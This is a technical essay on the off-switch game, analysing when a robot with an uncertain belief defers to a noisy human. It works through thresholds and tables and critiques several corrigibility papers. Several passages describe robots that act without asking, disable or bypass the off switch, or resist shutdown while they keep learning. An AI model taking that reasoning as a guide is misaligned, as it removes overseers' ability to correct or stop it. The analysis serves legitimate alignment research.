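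- the odds that the robot's fallback is right are exp(2|μ|x/σ²) to 1;
- the odds that the human chooses right are exp(x/β) to 1.

The logarithms of these odds are 2|μ|x/σ² and x/β. Both are straight lines through the origin, so the steeper one is higher at every stake. The human is therefore the better judge at every stake if 1/β > 2|μ|/σ², or equivalently β < σ²/(2|μ|). If the inequality is reversed, the robot is the better judge at every stake.

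It remains to connect this with Δ. Let h(x) be the probability that the human chooses right at stake x, and r(x) the probability that the fallback is right. If both would be right, or both wrong, deferring changes nothing. If she is right and the fallback is wrong, deferring gains x, either by securing a benefit or by avoiding a harm. If she is wrong and the fallback is right, deferring loses x. At a given stake her chance of being right is the same for both signs of U, so the two probabilities multiply, and the average gain is x·[h(1 − r) − r(1 − h)] = x·(h − r). Averaging over the belief gives

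Δ = E[ |U|·(h(|U|) − r(|U|)) ]

Below the threshold, h exceeds r at every nonzero stake, so Δ is positive. Above it, r exceeds h, so Δ is negative. The argument holds for both positive and negative μ.

It also gives β* a meaning of its own. The fallback is right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x/β*)), which is the logistic rule again with β* in place of β. Left to itself, the robot judges exactly as reliably as a Boltzmann-rational human whose noise is σ²/(2|μ|). It should defer to anyone less noisy than that. In the running example the robot is as good a judge as a person with β = 2:

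| Stake (size of U) | Robot's fallback wrong | Human wrong, β = 1 | Human wrong, β = 2 | Human wrong, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 38% | 44% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 12% | 27% |
| Overall | 31% | 20% | 31% | 39% |

The robot's overall error rate of 31% is the probability that U is negative. A human at the threshold is wrong just as often, but not always in the same cases. With β = 2, she switches the robot off in 39.8% of cases, and exactly half of those shutdowns are mistakes.

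Wängberg and colleagues say informally that the robot's choice depends on its confidence in its own decision and in the human's. They add that the robot may process data faster and more rationally but knows less about U. For a Gaussian belief and a logistic human, each confidence reduces to one number, σ²/(2|μ|) for the robot and β for the human. Whether the robot should defer is then the same at every stake size, so it would gain nothing by learning the size before deciding. This holds only if both lines are straight, and with another belief or another kind of human error they could cross.

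### Acting or shutting down

The robot defers if the mean μ satisfies |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). It acts without asking if μ is above this range and shuts itself down if μ is below it. For example, if σ = 2 and β = 4, the range is from −0.5 to 0.5.

The robot acts or shuts itself down without deferring because it judges better than the human does, but the two choices have very different consequences for her. A robot with mean 1 that acts on its own does harm 31% of the time, and she cannot stop it. A robot with mean −1 that shuts itself down does no harm but withholds a useful action 31% of the time, and under the rules of the game she cannot turn it back on. Agrawal and colleagues' verbal definition of a corrigible agent is one that weakly prefers waiting for approval to acting directly. Their formula also requires it to prefer waiting to switching off, which excludes the robot that shuts itself down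 too. Somebody worried mainly about machines that escape control would find that robot much less alarming than the one that acts on its own.

The robot's behaviour changes abruptly at the boundary, but the human's expected payoff does not. In the running example, deferring to a human with β = 1.99 gains less than 0.002, and deferring to one with β = 2.01 loses less than 0.002. At the boundary the robot is indifferent, and Agrawal and colleagues assume in an earlier version of their paper that an indifferent agent waits.

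The comparison of judges also explains why a robot with a mean of zero has no finite threshold. Whatever the size of the stake, the robot believes the action is equally likely to help or harm, so its own judgement is no better than chance and any human with finite noise does better. The gain from deferring may be tiny, such as about 0.05 when μ = 0, σ = 2 and β = 20. A robot with a mean slightly above or below zero has a finite but large threshold, which is β = 20 when σ = 2 and μ = 0.1.

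### What the robot would conclude from her answer

For a robot with a positive mean, the earlier test of whether a press of the off switch would change its mind comes from the equation

Δ = −Pr(off)·E[U | off]

where "off" is the event that she switches off a robot that has deferred to her. With β = 1 in the running example, Δ is 0.352 × 0.60, or about 0.21.

If the robot's expected value of U is negative, its alternative to deferring is to shut down, which has zero utility. Deferring therefore gains Δ = Pr(allowed)·E[U | allowed], so the robot defers exactly when the human's approval would raise its expected value of U above zero.

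The log-odds from the comparison of judges show when the human's press of the off switch changes whether the robot thinks an action is good. If the mean is positive, the log-odds that an action of size x is good are x/β* before the press. The press subtracts x/β, which leaves x/β* − x/β. If β is smaller than β*, this is negative for every x, so the action is now more likely to be bad than good. If β is larger than β*, the action is still more likely to be good, whatever its size.

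The published proof contains the same fact in another form. The shifted Gaussian f_m, centred on μ − σ²/(2β), is the robot's belief about U after a press, apart from a symmetric factor that gives less weight to values of U far from zero. The factor arises because a logistic human rarely stops a very good action, and it pulls the estimate towards zero. In the running example with β = 1, a press moves the centre from 1 to −1, and the symmetric factor brings the average back to −0.60. With β = 4, a press moves the centre only to 0.5 and the average to 0.47. With β = 2, the centre moves to zero and the average is also zero, because the factor weights positive and negative values equally.

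### Delegating and consulting

A robot that defers is delegating, because it commits to the human's decision before hearing it. It could instead consult her, hearing her decision first and then choosing for itself whether to act or shut down. The web essay *Local Trust* gives an example of delegating, in which someone must choose, before learning what Alice thinks of a bet, whether to let her decide on it. Letting her decide is the better choice even though she is overconfident.

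Consulting can never make the robot worse off on average, as long as asking is free. The reason is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives a version in which an agent learns which one of several possible events E has happened, updates its probabilities and then picks the best option. The average result is at least as good as choosing at once:

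Σ Pr(E)·max E[option | E] ≥ max E[option]

where each maximum is over the available options. The proof is almost immediate. After learning E, the agent could still choose the option that looked best beforehand. If it does so every time, it gets the right-hand side, and picking the best option for each E can only improve on that.

In the off-switch game the events are "she allows it" and "she presses the switch". Consider a positive mean. Her approval only strengthens the robot's view that the action is good, so it acts. If she presses the switch, it shuts down when E[U | off] is negative and acts anyway when it is positive. Compared with acting at once, consulting therefore gains −Pr(off)·E[U | off] when that is positive, and nothing otherwise. That is just the larger of Δ and 0, and the same holds for a negative mean. In the running example, where acting at once is worth 1, the values are:

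| β | Delegating | Consulting | What a consulting robot does after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.396 | 1.396 | Shuts down |
| 1 | 1.210 | 1.210 | Shuts down |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 0.792 | 1 | Acts anyway |
| infinity | 0.500 | 1 | Acts anyway |

Up to the threshold, delegating and consulting are worth the same, because the robot would follow her decision even if it were free not to. Beyond the threshold, the whole loss from delegating comes from having to carry out a decision that the robot would ignore if it could. Her decision is still informative at β = 4, where a press cuts the robot's estimate of U by more than half, but not by enough to change what the robot does.

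Neth uses an AI assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, to distinguish deferring to her from hearing her answer and then choosing. The assistant believes that the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40. Deferring to an Alice who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If she instead gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, whatever the stakes, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing is worth exactly 40, because the assistant books the hotel whatever she says. An error rate of about 1.2% cancels the advantage of deferring. As Neth points out, deferring gives the assistant information but also removes some of its options, so Good's theorem doesn't apply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison with free information still holds for a rational human, since the robot would never want to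 overrule her.

Good's theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Neth argues that real AI systems may not meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can prefer not to know something, because the information might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that puts any probability on updating wrongly can have good reason to refuse free information. A robot of either kind might not consult the human even when her answer would have been useful. The robot in the off-switch game satisfies both conditions by assumption.

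### Is this obedience?

A robot below the threshold does what the human decides, but it need not be treating her decision as an order, since it would behave the same way if it were merely consulting her. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay about the Berkeley research centre where the off-switch game originated, makes this point about an AI designed to be so good that nobody would need to stop it. Such an AI follows commands only in the sense that it uses them as information about what people want.

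Suppose two robots face the same person, and σ and the human's noise are both 2, so that the boundary is at a mean of 1. Both robots consult her and see her press the switch. The one with mean 0.9 shuts down and the one with mean 1.1 goes ahead, only because they started with slightly different opinions of the action. Obedience in the ordinary sense wouldn't depend on the robot's prior opinion.

Philosophers who write about deferring to experts also use a stronger notion of deference than the one in the off-switch game. *Deference Done Better* (2021) defines deferring to someone as preferring to make *any* decision using that person's opinions instead of one's own. A robot in the off-switch game chooses whether to defer on one action at a time, so it may leave one decision to a person and make the next itself because it is more certain about that one.

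*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines obedience in a way that doesn't depend on what the robot believes. A system is obedient if it is certain to shut down whenever an outside intervention sets the human's request to "shut down". A robot that disables its switch and acts would pass a weaker test that looked only at requests the human actually makes, because it never lets her make one. It fails Carey and Everitt's definition because it would not have shut down if the request had somehow come. A consulting robot past its threshold fails both tests.

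Milli and colleagues instead measure obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order it receives. A consulting robot with the running belief is 100% obedient as long as β is below 2. Just above 2, its obedience drops to 60%, and it follows only orders that match what it would have done anyway. Its usefulness to the human doesn't drop. Because she and the robot receive the same payoff in the model, she is better off with a robot that disobeys her past the threshold. If her β is 4, a robot that always obeyed her would lower her average payoff by 0.208.

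That calculation assumes the robot's belief is correct. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey. But because they expect any real robot's model of human preferences to contain mistakes, they advise designers to err on the side of obedience until then. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want. Neth objects that when the human sometimes errs, whether the robot defers depends on its prior belief about what the human wants, which is presumably just as hard to get right.

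*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how much a human can lose when a robot ignores her orders. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal framework behind assistance games.) The robot has a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function, and doesn't know it. In half of the cases with the error, the robot takes an action that reduces the human's payoff by 50, whatever she orders. These cases lower her expected payoff by 2.5, and the most she can gain in the game is 2, so she can't get a positive expected payoff whatever orders she gives. Her own errors have almost no effect on this result, because the robot assumes that she chooses at random less than 1% of the time. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can get an expected payoff of 0.9.

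A hard-coded shutdown makes the human's decision binding, as delegating does, so it gives a confident robot the same reason to avoid asking. When Carey adds a path that bypasses the state in which the button works, the faulty robot takes it, and the human's expected payoff is negative again. A robot past its threshold therefore acts without asking if her decision would bind it, and otherwise can ask and then act regardless of her answer.

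## How the robot's uncertainty trades off against the human's reliability

Solving the threshold condition for σ gives the least uncertainty with which a robot will defer to a given person:

σ ≥ √(2β|μ|)

If one person is four times as noisy as another, a robot needs twice the standard deviation to defer to her. For a robot whose mean is 1, the requirement looks like this:

| Human's noise β | Smallest σ at which the robot defers | Chance, at that σ, that the action does harm |
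|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 31% |
| 8 | 4 | 40% |
| 32 | 8 | 45% |

The last column shows how likely harm must seem to the robot before it defers to each person. Someone with β = 0.125 chooses wrongly about once in 3,000 decisions when the stake is 1, and the robot defers to her even if it estimates only a 2% chance of harm. For someone with β = 32, the robot must consider the action nearly as likely to hurt as to help. For any β, a large enough σ will make the robot defer, because the required chance of harm approaches 50% without reaching it.

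### The toddler's place on the map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ with σ on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis. For a fixed mean μ, the boundary is the parabola β = σ²/(2|μ|), which has its lowest point at the origin. The robot defers below the curve and takes its fallback above it. A mean further from zero flattens the parabola and shrinks the region where the robot defers. As the mean approaches zero, the parabola steepens until the region below it fills the plane.

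The parabola is almost flat near the origin, so a confident robot tolerates very little noise. With a mean of 1, the threshold is 0.125 at σ = 0.5 and 0.005 at σ = 0.1. Neth similarly argues that a hotel-booking assistant will book without asking Alice if it is confident enough, however rarely she gives a misleading answer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues place their example of a toddler in a self-driving car in the upper left of the plot for a positive mean, where σ is low and β is high. Suppose the car's belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The toddler is far above the curve, but an adult who makes one mistake in a thousand decisions when the stake is 1 (β ≈ 0.145) is above it too. The example therefore depends as much on the car's confidence as on the passenger's age.

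Milli and colleagues give a related example of a car that should yield to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Snow plausibly increases the car's uncertainty. If σ doubles to 1, the threshold rises fourfold to 0.5, and a passenger has to choose correctly only about 88% of the time at a stake of 1, which an attentive adult could manage.

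The passenger's β can change too. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he would not always want a self-driving car to wait for its passenger, because a passenger who must first turn her attention back to the road has a higher effective β. This higher β moves her case straight up on the plot while she works out what is happening.

### Why only ratios matter

Since μ, σ and β are all in units of utility, a change of unit rescales them together and leaves the robot's best move the same. The decision can therefore depend only on ratios. Dividing the threshold condition by σ shows which ones:

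(|μ|/σ) × (β/σ) ≤ 1/2

The first ratio is the robot's confidence in its fallback, and the second is the human's noise relative to the spread of values the robot considers possible. In the running example with β = 2, the ratios are 1/2 and 1, which puts the robot on the boundary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* points out that utilities inferred from comparisons have no absolute scale, so a robot that learns from comparisons could not use a rule that needed one.

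Raising the stakes for the same person is different from changing units, because her β stays fixed. If μ and σ both grow tenfold, the robot is as confident as before, but its threshold for β grows tenfold. For example, suppose β = 1 and the robot is 69% sure that its action is good. With mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4, the threshold is 0.4, which is below β, so the robot acts alone. With mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the threshold rises to 2, so the robot asks her.

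Under the logistic rule, the robot handles small matters alone and brings large ones to the human, which is welcome. Neth worries about a robot that is fairly sure it should carry out a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. Under this rule, the high stakes of that decision give the robot more reason to ask. But in Neth's own model, the human's error rate is the same at every stake, so raising the stakes makes no difference.

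### When more uncertainty weakens the incentive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sum up their analysis by writing that a more uncertain agent has a stronger incentive to preserve its off switch. For a rational human and a Gaussian belief with a fixed mean, this is correct. Differentiating the gain from deferring to her gives

dΔ/dσ = φ(μ/σ)

which is positive at every σ. With a noisy human, the statement can fail. Take a mean of 1 and β = 0.2:

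| σ | Δ, rational human | Δ, human with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | −0.009 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | −0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.010 |
| 0.63 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.068 |

A robot certain that U is 1 loses 0.007 by deferring, because the human wrongly stops it 0.7% of the time. As the robot's uncertainty σ grows, the gain from deferring, Δ, falls to about −0.012 near σ = 0.4, then rises. It reaches zero at σ = √0.4 ≈ 0.63, the boundary given by the formula for the required uncertainty.

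The dip comes from moderately useful actions. If U is 0.6 instead of 1, the human stops the action 4.7% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.028. If U is 1.4, the loss is 0.001. An even mixture of these two cases has an average loss of about 0.015, more than twice the loss at U = 1. Cases like these are common at σ = 0.4, but U is negative only 0.6% of the time. The robot is therefore less sure how good the action is but still nearly sure that it is good, so the human has almost no harm to prevent.

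As the robot's uncertainty grows from zero, Δ falls at first if |μ| exceeds 2.4β, or equivalently if the human errs less than about 8% of the time at a stake equal to the robot's mean. This follows from the second derivative, with respect to U, of the payoff from deferring relative to acting. Spreading the belief slightly around its mean lowers the average payoff if the function bends downward there, and for the logistic rule it does so wherever |U| is more than 2.4β. Oddly, the dip therefore occurs with fairly reliable people. With μ = 1 and β = 1, the mean is below the threshold, so Δ rises from the start.

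The dip never changes the robot's move, because Δ is negative throughout it. Agrawal and colleagues write that higher uncertainty leads to corrigibility. This is true of the boundary, because at a fixed mean and β, raising σ can switch a robot from acting to deferring but never the reverse. But a designer who adds a little uncertainty to a very confident robot, hoping to bring it closer to deferring, may at first strengthen its preference for acting alone. Wängberg and colleagues describe the original result more cautiously as a "fine balance" between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

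### What learning does to the threshold

The one-round game takes the robot's belief as given. Suppose that before the game the robot observes the action's value n times, each time with independent Gaussian error of variance 4, and that its belief begins with mean 1 and variance 4. After n observations its variance is 4/(1 + n). If the observations average 1, the mean stays at 1, and the threshold is

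β* = 2/(1 + n)

| Observations | σ | Threshold β* | Chance that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 31% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.4 | 13% |

When the human has β = 0.5, the robot is exactly indifferent between deferring and acting after the third observation, and from the fourth onward it prefers to act without her. By then it still sees a 13% chance of doing harm. A more reliable human, with β = 0.1, keeps the robot's deference until the nineteenth observation.

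The mean usually moves as well, and a general formula takes account of this. When a Gaussian belief absorbs evidence with Gaussian error, the ratio of its mean to its variance simply adds up. After n observations with average ȳ and error variance s², a belief that began with mean μ and variance σ² has

1/β* = 2·|μ/σ² + nȳ/s²|

An observation of exactly zero therefore leaves the threshold unchanged, because it reduces the robot's uncertainty and pulls the mean towards zero in the same proportion. Evidence that agrees with the fallback lowers the threshold, making the robot less willing to defer, while contrary evidence raises it at first. If the first observation in the example is −1, the mean falls to zero, and the robot will defer to anyone with finite noise. If later observations also average −1, the threshold falls again, reaching 0.5 after the fifth. If the human's noise exceeds that,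 the robot shuts itself down without asking.

Milli and colleagues found the same general decline in simulations where a robot learned from a person's orders, with the robot obeying less over time until it followed only the orders that were best for her. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that uncertainty about the objective falls over time, and that a person who knows this might choose her early actions partly to inform the robot for later rounds.

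Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses the decline as an objection to the whole approach. Astral Codex Ten identifies it as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In its example, an AI is unsure which of three utility functions is correct and believes that humans know. When its programmers approach the shutdown button, the AI concludes that the function it thought most likely is wrong, and it may well prefer to let them take over. But it could instead avoid shutdown, keep gathering evidence, and then pursue whatever objective it settles on. An AI that foresees this option can have a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

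In the running example, this takes only two observations. Deferring to a human with β = 1 is worth 1.210. Suppose the robot could instead disable its switch, make some of the observations described above, and then decide alone. This would be worth 1.200 with one observation and 1.270 with two, so with two the robot would bypass a person whose noise is only half its threshold. If the robot could make the observations first and still ask her, it would do at least as well as with either plan, so the incentive to disable the switch depends on having to choose between them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the only source of information, but they note that with other sources a robot might disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

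If the robot's starting belief is well calibrated and its evidence is sound, the human loses nothing on average when the robot stops deferring. Arbital accepts that people could let an AI learn at any speed if they knew how to specify a starting belief that reliably led to the right values. The objection is that nobody knows how to do this, and that an AI becoming confident in the wrong values would be hardest to stop when people most needed to stop it. If the starting belief gives the true values zero probability, more evidence cannot correct it.

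### What overstated uncertainty costs

If learning makes the robot defer less, a designer might try to restore deference by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this by modeling a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how U is distributed among customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of her own U. The designer can keep the robot uncertain by programming it to believe that these estimates are noisier than they are.

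In calculations that varied the standard deviation of the robot's belief, the game's average utility was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, the belief that follows from the human's true noise level. Greater uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but beyond that point it also lowered average utility.

A case with a single action shows how such a loss arises. Suppose the correct belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the human's β is 2. An honest robot defers only when β is below 0.5, so it acts, for an expected value of 1. If the designer raises the robot's stated standard deviation to slightly above 2 and leaves the mean alone, the robot defers. Under the correct belief, deferring to this human has an expected value of 0.728, so the inflation loses 0.272. With a human whose β is 0.4, the same inflation loses nothing, because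 the honest robot would defer to her too.

The designer's method can never make the robot more uncertain than market research left it, because a robot that thinks the customer's estimate is worthless keeps its starting belief. For some customers, the method reduces deference. Suppose the robot starts with mean 1 and variance 4, and the customer's estimate is −1 with a true error variance of 4. The correct belief then has mean zero, and the robot should defer to anyone with finite noise. If the designer has told the robot that the error variance is 12, the robot gives her estimate too little weight, ends with mean 0.5 and variance 3, and defers only if her noise is below a threshold of 3.

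Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how many actions the robot could choose from. The more options it had, the more utility the customers lost for a given increase in the incentive to defer. They observe that a robot with no idea of its user's preferences can't pick the right action to propose. In the game, the human can veto a poor proposal but can't replace it with a better one. They conclude that securing oversight is probably harder for systems that face more complex decisions.

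### Accurate beliefs or reliable deference

"The Off-Switch Game" advises designers to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. This is a sound way to maximise average utility if the designer knows the correct uncertainty. But it doesn't make the robot defer reliably, because a robot with accurate uncertainty stops deferring wherever the human is above the parabola.

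If the designer might have misjudged the robot's uncertainty, wrongly acting alone can lose much more than wrongly deferring. When the mean is right and there is only one action, wrongly deferring loses at most |μ|/2, which is the loss when the human chooses at random. The loss from wrongly acting alone grows with the true σ, without limit. Suppose a robot has mean 1 and a stated σ of 1, and the human's β is 1, so the robot acts without her. If the true σ is 2, she loses 0.210 on average. If it is 5, she loses about 1.4, whereas wrongly deferring would lose her at most 0.5. This is a reason to round uncertainty up when there are few options and the designer doubts the estimate.

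A designer could also make the robot defer more by having it overestimate people's reliability. For a given mean, the condition depends only on σ²/β, so cutting the robot's estimate of β to a quarter moves the boundary as far as doubling σ. Neth argues against relying on such deception because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of human psychology. A system that ruled out misleading signals would do badly at these tasks and probably never be used in critical settings. He adds that wrong models can also cause failures of deference.

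Milli and colleagues' simulations suggest that when a robot infers what a person wants, considering too many features is much safer than considering too few. Robots given extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than ones with the correct model, and they still eventually outperformed a robot that obeyed every order. Robots that lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than the robot that always obeyed. Benavoli and his co-authors, in the signalling-game paper, leave open whether designers could use knowledge of human utilities to build starting beliefs that favour deferring. They consider this especially important for high-stakes uses.

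Filan wanted a firmer, "uncalculated" deference in which the robot complies even when it thinks the order is a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell replied that different settings call for a strict off switch, a soft one or none. Carey favours systems whose obedience to shutdown commands depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on an entire prior and reward function being right.

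Deference past the threshold still lowers expected utility under a fixed rule of this kind. In the single-action example, a rule that forced the robot to ask would cause the same loss of 0.272 as the inflated belief, because the human would make the same decisions. But the rule leaves the robot's belief accurate, so it can still choose the best action to propose, which matters more when it has more options. For a designer willing to accept the loss, a rule is therefore better than a false belief, provided the robot can't get around it.

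## Thresholds under other kinds of error and other beliefs

The formula β* = σ²/(2|μ|) applies only to a logistic human and a Gaussian belief. With other errors or other beliefs, the robot usually still has a threshold, but it generally has to be calculated numerically and can be several times larger or smaller than the formula gives. Wängberg and colleagues rework the game without either assumption and reduce the robot's decision to five numbers.

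### Five statistics

A human with two options can go wrong in only one way, by picking the worse one. Wängberg and colleagues call her anti-rational when she does so and rational otherwise, and they let the probability of each differ between good and bad actions. The robot then needs to know:

- p⁺, the probability that U is zero or more (p⁻ = 1 − p⁺ is the probability that it is negative);
- e⁺, the average of U when it is zero or more;
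- e⁻, the average of U when it is negative, which is itself a negative number;
- r⁺, the probability that she chooses correctly when U is zero or more, by allowing the action;
- r⁻, the probability that she chooses correctly when U is negative, by switching the robot off.

Acting is worth p⁺e⁺ + p⁻e⁻, which is just μ. A robot that defers carries out a good action with probability r⁺ and a bad one with probability 1 − r⁻, so deferring is worth p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻. Subtracting the second from the first gives the condition for acting over deferring:

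p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ > 0

The first term is the benefit lost when she stops good actions. The second term is negative, and its magnitude is the harm she prevents. A robot whose belief has a negative mean compares deferring with shutting down rather than with acting, and it defers when p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻ is positive.

Corollary 10 in the paper prints a different condition for acting, −p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ > 0. Neither term can be positive, so under it no robot would ever prefer acting, even to deferring to a coin toss. The error comes from an extra p⁺e⁺ that appears between two consecutive lines of the proof. Adding p⁺e⁺ to the printed condition changes the first term to p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ and gives the correct result. The statement of Theorem 9, which the corollary relies on, also has r⁻ where its proof correctly has 1 − r⁻.

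In the running example (mean 1, standard deviation 2), p⁺e⁺ is 1.396 and p⁻e⁻ is −0.396. The human is worth asking if she is at least 3.5 times as likely to stop a harmful action as a useful one. A nervous person who stops every harmful action meets this standard if she stops no more than 28% of the useful ones. Someone who clicks "allow" out of habit and stops only one harmful action in ten meets it only if she stops fewer than 3% of the useful ones.

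### The same error rate at every stake

Some people don't or can't become more careful as the stakes rise. Wängberg and colleagues mention millisecond stock trading, where a human cannot process the data in time. A larger order would hardly make her more accurate there.

Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability q whatever the action is worth. Then r⁺ and r⁻ both equal 1 − q, and a robot with a positive mean acts when q·E[max(U, 0)] exceeds (1 − q)·E[max(−U, 0)]. Solving for q gives the threshold error rate:

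q* = E[max(−U, 0)] / E|U|

In the running example this is 0.396/1.791, or 22%. The expression ½(1 − |μ|/E|U|) gives the same number and also covers negative means.

A logistic human at her threshold, β = 2, errs 31% of the time. Her errors reduce utility by an average of 0.396 per decision, as do those of the constant-rate human. This is exactly what the robot would gain by deferring to someone who never erred. But the average loss per error is 1.28 for the logistic human and 1.79 for the constant-rate human. The table shows where the errors fall, as percentages of all decisions.

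| Stake (size of U) | Share of decisions | Logistic errors, β = 2 | Errors at a constant 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 34% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 48% | 13.6% | 10.5% |
| Above 3 | 18% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| All | 100% | 30.9% | 22.1% |

The logistic human makes about half of her errors when the stakes are below 1, and these errors do little damage. When the robot is more confident, the gap widens between the error rates it accepts from logistic and constant-rate humans. If its belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it stops deferring if a logistic human errs in more than 2.3% of decisions, or a constant-rate human in more than 0.4%.

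A constant error rate also changes which decisions the robot should hand over. At a stake of x, this robot's own judgement is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(x/2)), which falls below 22% once x passes 2.5. A human who always errs 22% of the time is therefore the better judge only at stakes below 2.5. If the robot could learn the size of U before choosing, it would defer to her below that threshold and decide alone above it, gaining about 0.08 on average. With a logistic human and a Gaussian belief, knowing the size would gain it nothing.

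### Reliability that varies with the stakes

Wängberg and colleagues' theorem doesn't quite cover arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary irrationality, although they present it as a complete characterisation for both. The product r⁺e⁺ is correct only if, among good actions, the human's reliability is unrelated to how good they are. The same must hold among bad actions for r⁻, and the logistic human violates both conditions.

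In the running example with β = 2, the human allows 71% of good actions and stops 65% of bad ones. At those rates, the five-statistic condition favours acting by 0.147, although acting and deferring are worth the same. A robot that relied on this condition would stop deferring at a β of about 1.2.

Weighting each decision by its stake fixes this. Let r⁺ be the share of the available benefit that the human lets through, and r⁻ the share of the possible harm that she prevents. For the same human these are 79% and 73%, and the condition correctly gives zero. With this change, the five numbers are enough for any human and any belief. But computing the weighted rates requires knowing π(U) and the full belief, which are already enough to calculate Δ directly.

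Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) simplify further in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*. Their appendix gives an algorithm that averages, over the robot's belief, a logistic human's chance of choosing correctly, and otherwise uses only p⁺ from that belief. They argue that the solution depends only on the order of preferences, but the formula for q* shows that the sizes of the utilities generally matter too.

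Suppose good actions count as +1 and bad ones as −1. A robot that thinks the action is probably good then defers whenever the human's average error rate is below p⁻, which is 31% in the running example. This rule happens to be exactly right for logistic errors, because a logistic human at the threshold is wrong as often as the robot's own fallback. The robot defers too readily if the human has the same error rate at every stake. If that rate is 25%, the robot defers and loses 0.052 on average compared with acting.

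### Is anti-rationality a reasonable model?

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* calls it counterintuitive to model a non-rational human as someone who minimises her own utility. The follow-up by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, changes the word to "unrealistic". Both papers also object that Wängberg and colleagues' robot never learns anything from the human's preferences. (Both misdescribe the model slightly, taking the probability that the action is good for the probability that the robot is uncertain.)

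The criticism is fair as a point about psychology, since hardly anyone who presses the wrong button is trying to do harm. But it doesn't affect the robot's decision in the one-round game, because when there are only two options, the wrong one is also the worst.

The difference between a confused person and a malicious one matters once there are more than two options. In Dable-Heath and colleagues' game with two robots, both may ask at once, and the human then chooses among four outcomes. In one example, these are worth 3, 4, 1 and 2. An anti-rational human picks the outcome worth 1, whereas someone who picks at random among the three wrong outcomes gets 2 on average. The anti-rational model exaggerates the harm from honest mistakes in this example, and could make robots too reluctant to ask. It fits a person who wants something else entirely, and Dable-Heath and colleagues describe the extreme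 case, a human who is always anti-rational, as rational but misaligned.

### Gaussian choice noise

The human in the signalling-game paper follows Thurstone's probit model, with independent Gaussian noise on the value of each option. The robot learns her utility function from a set of her earlier comparisons. The paper approximates the robot's belief about that function by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so the robot's belief about the utility of any single action is Gaussian.

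The paper's formula for the value of deferring allows both the new action and the status quo to have uncertain values. In the off-switch game the status quo is worth exactly 0, so most of the terms vanish. Let τ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two noises. What remains is

value of deferring = μ·Φ(μ/s) + (σ²/s)·φ(μ/s), where s = √(σ² + τ²)

Without noise s equals σ, and this is the earlier formula for a rational human. Noise enters only by making s larger. For a positive mean the threshold is the τ at which deferring is worth μ. With k = μ/s, that happens when

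(σ²/μ²)·k·φ(k) = Φ(−k)

This equation has no closed solution, but solving it numerically is easy. In the running example k is 0.258, so s is 3.88 and τ is about 3.3. Each option carries its own noise, with a standard deviation of τ/√2, or 2.35. (The paper's payoff formula includes the factor of √2, but its printed choice probability omits it.)

A logistic human at the threshold has noise with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so the two thresholds are close. The error rates are closer still:

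| Stake (size of U) | Logistic error rate, noise 3.6 | Gaussian error rate, noise 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 38.2% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Overall | 30.9% | 31.0% |

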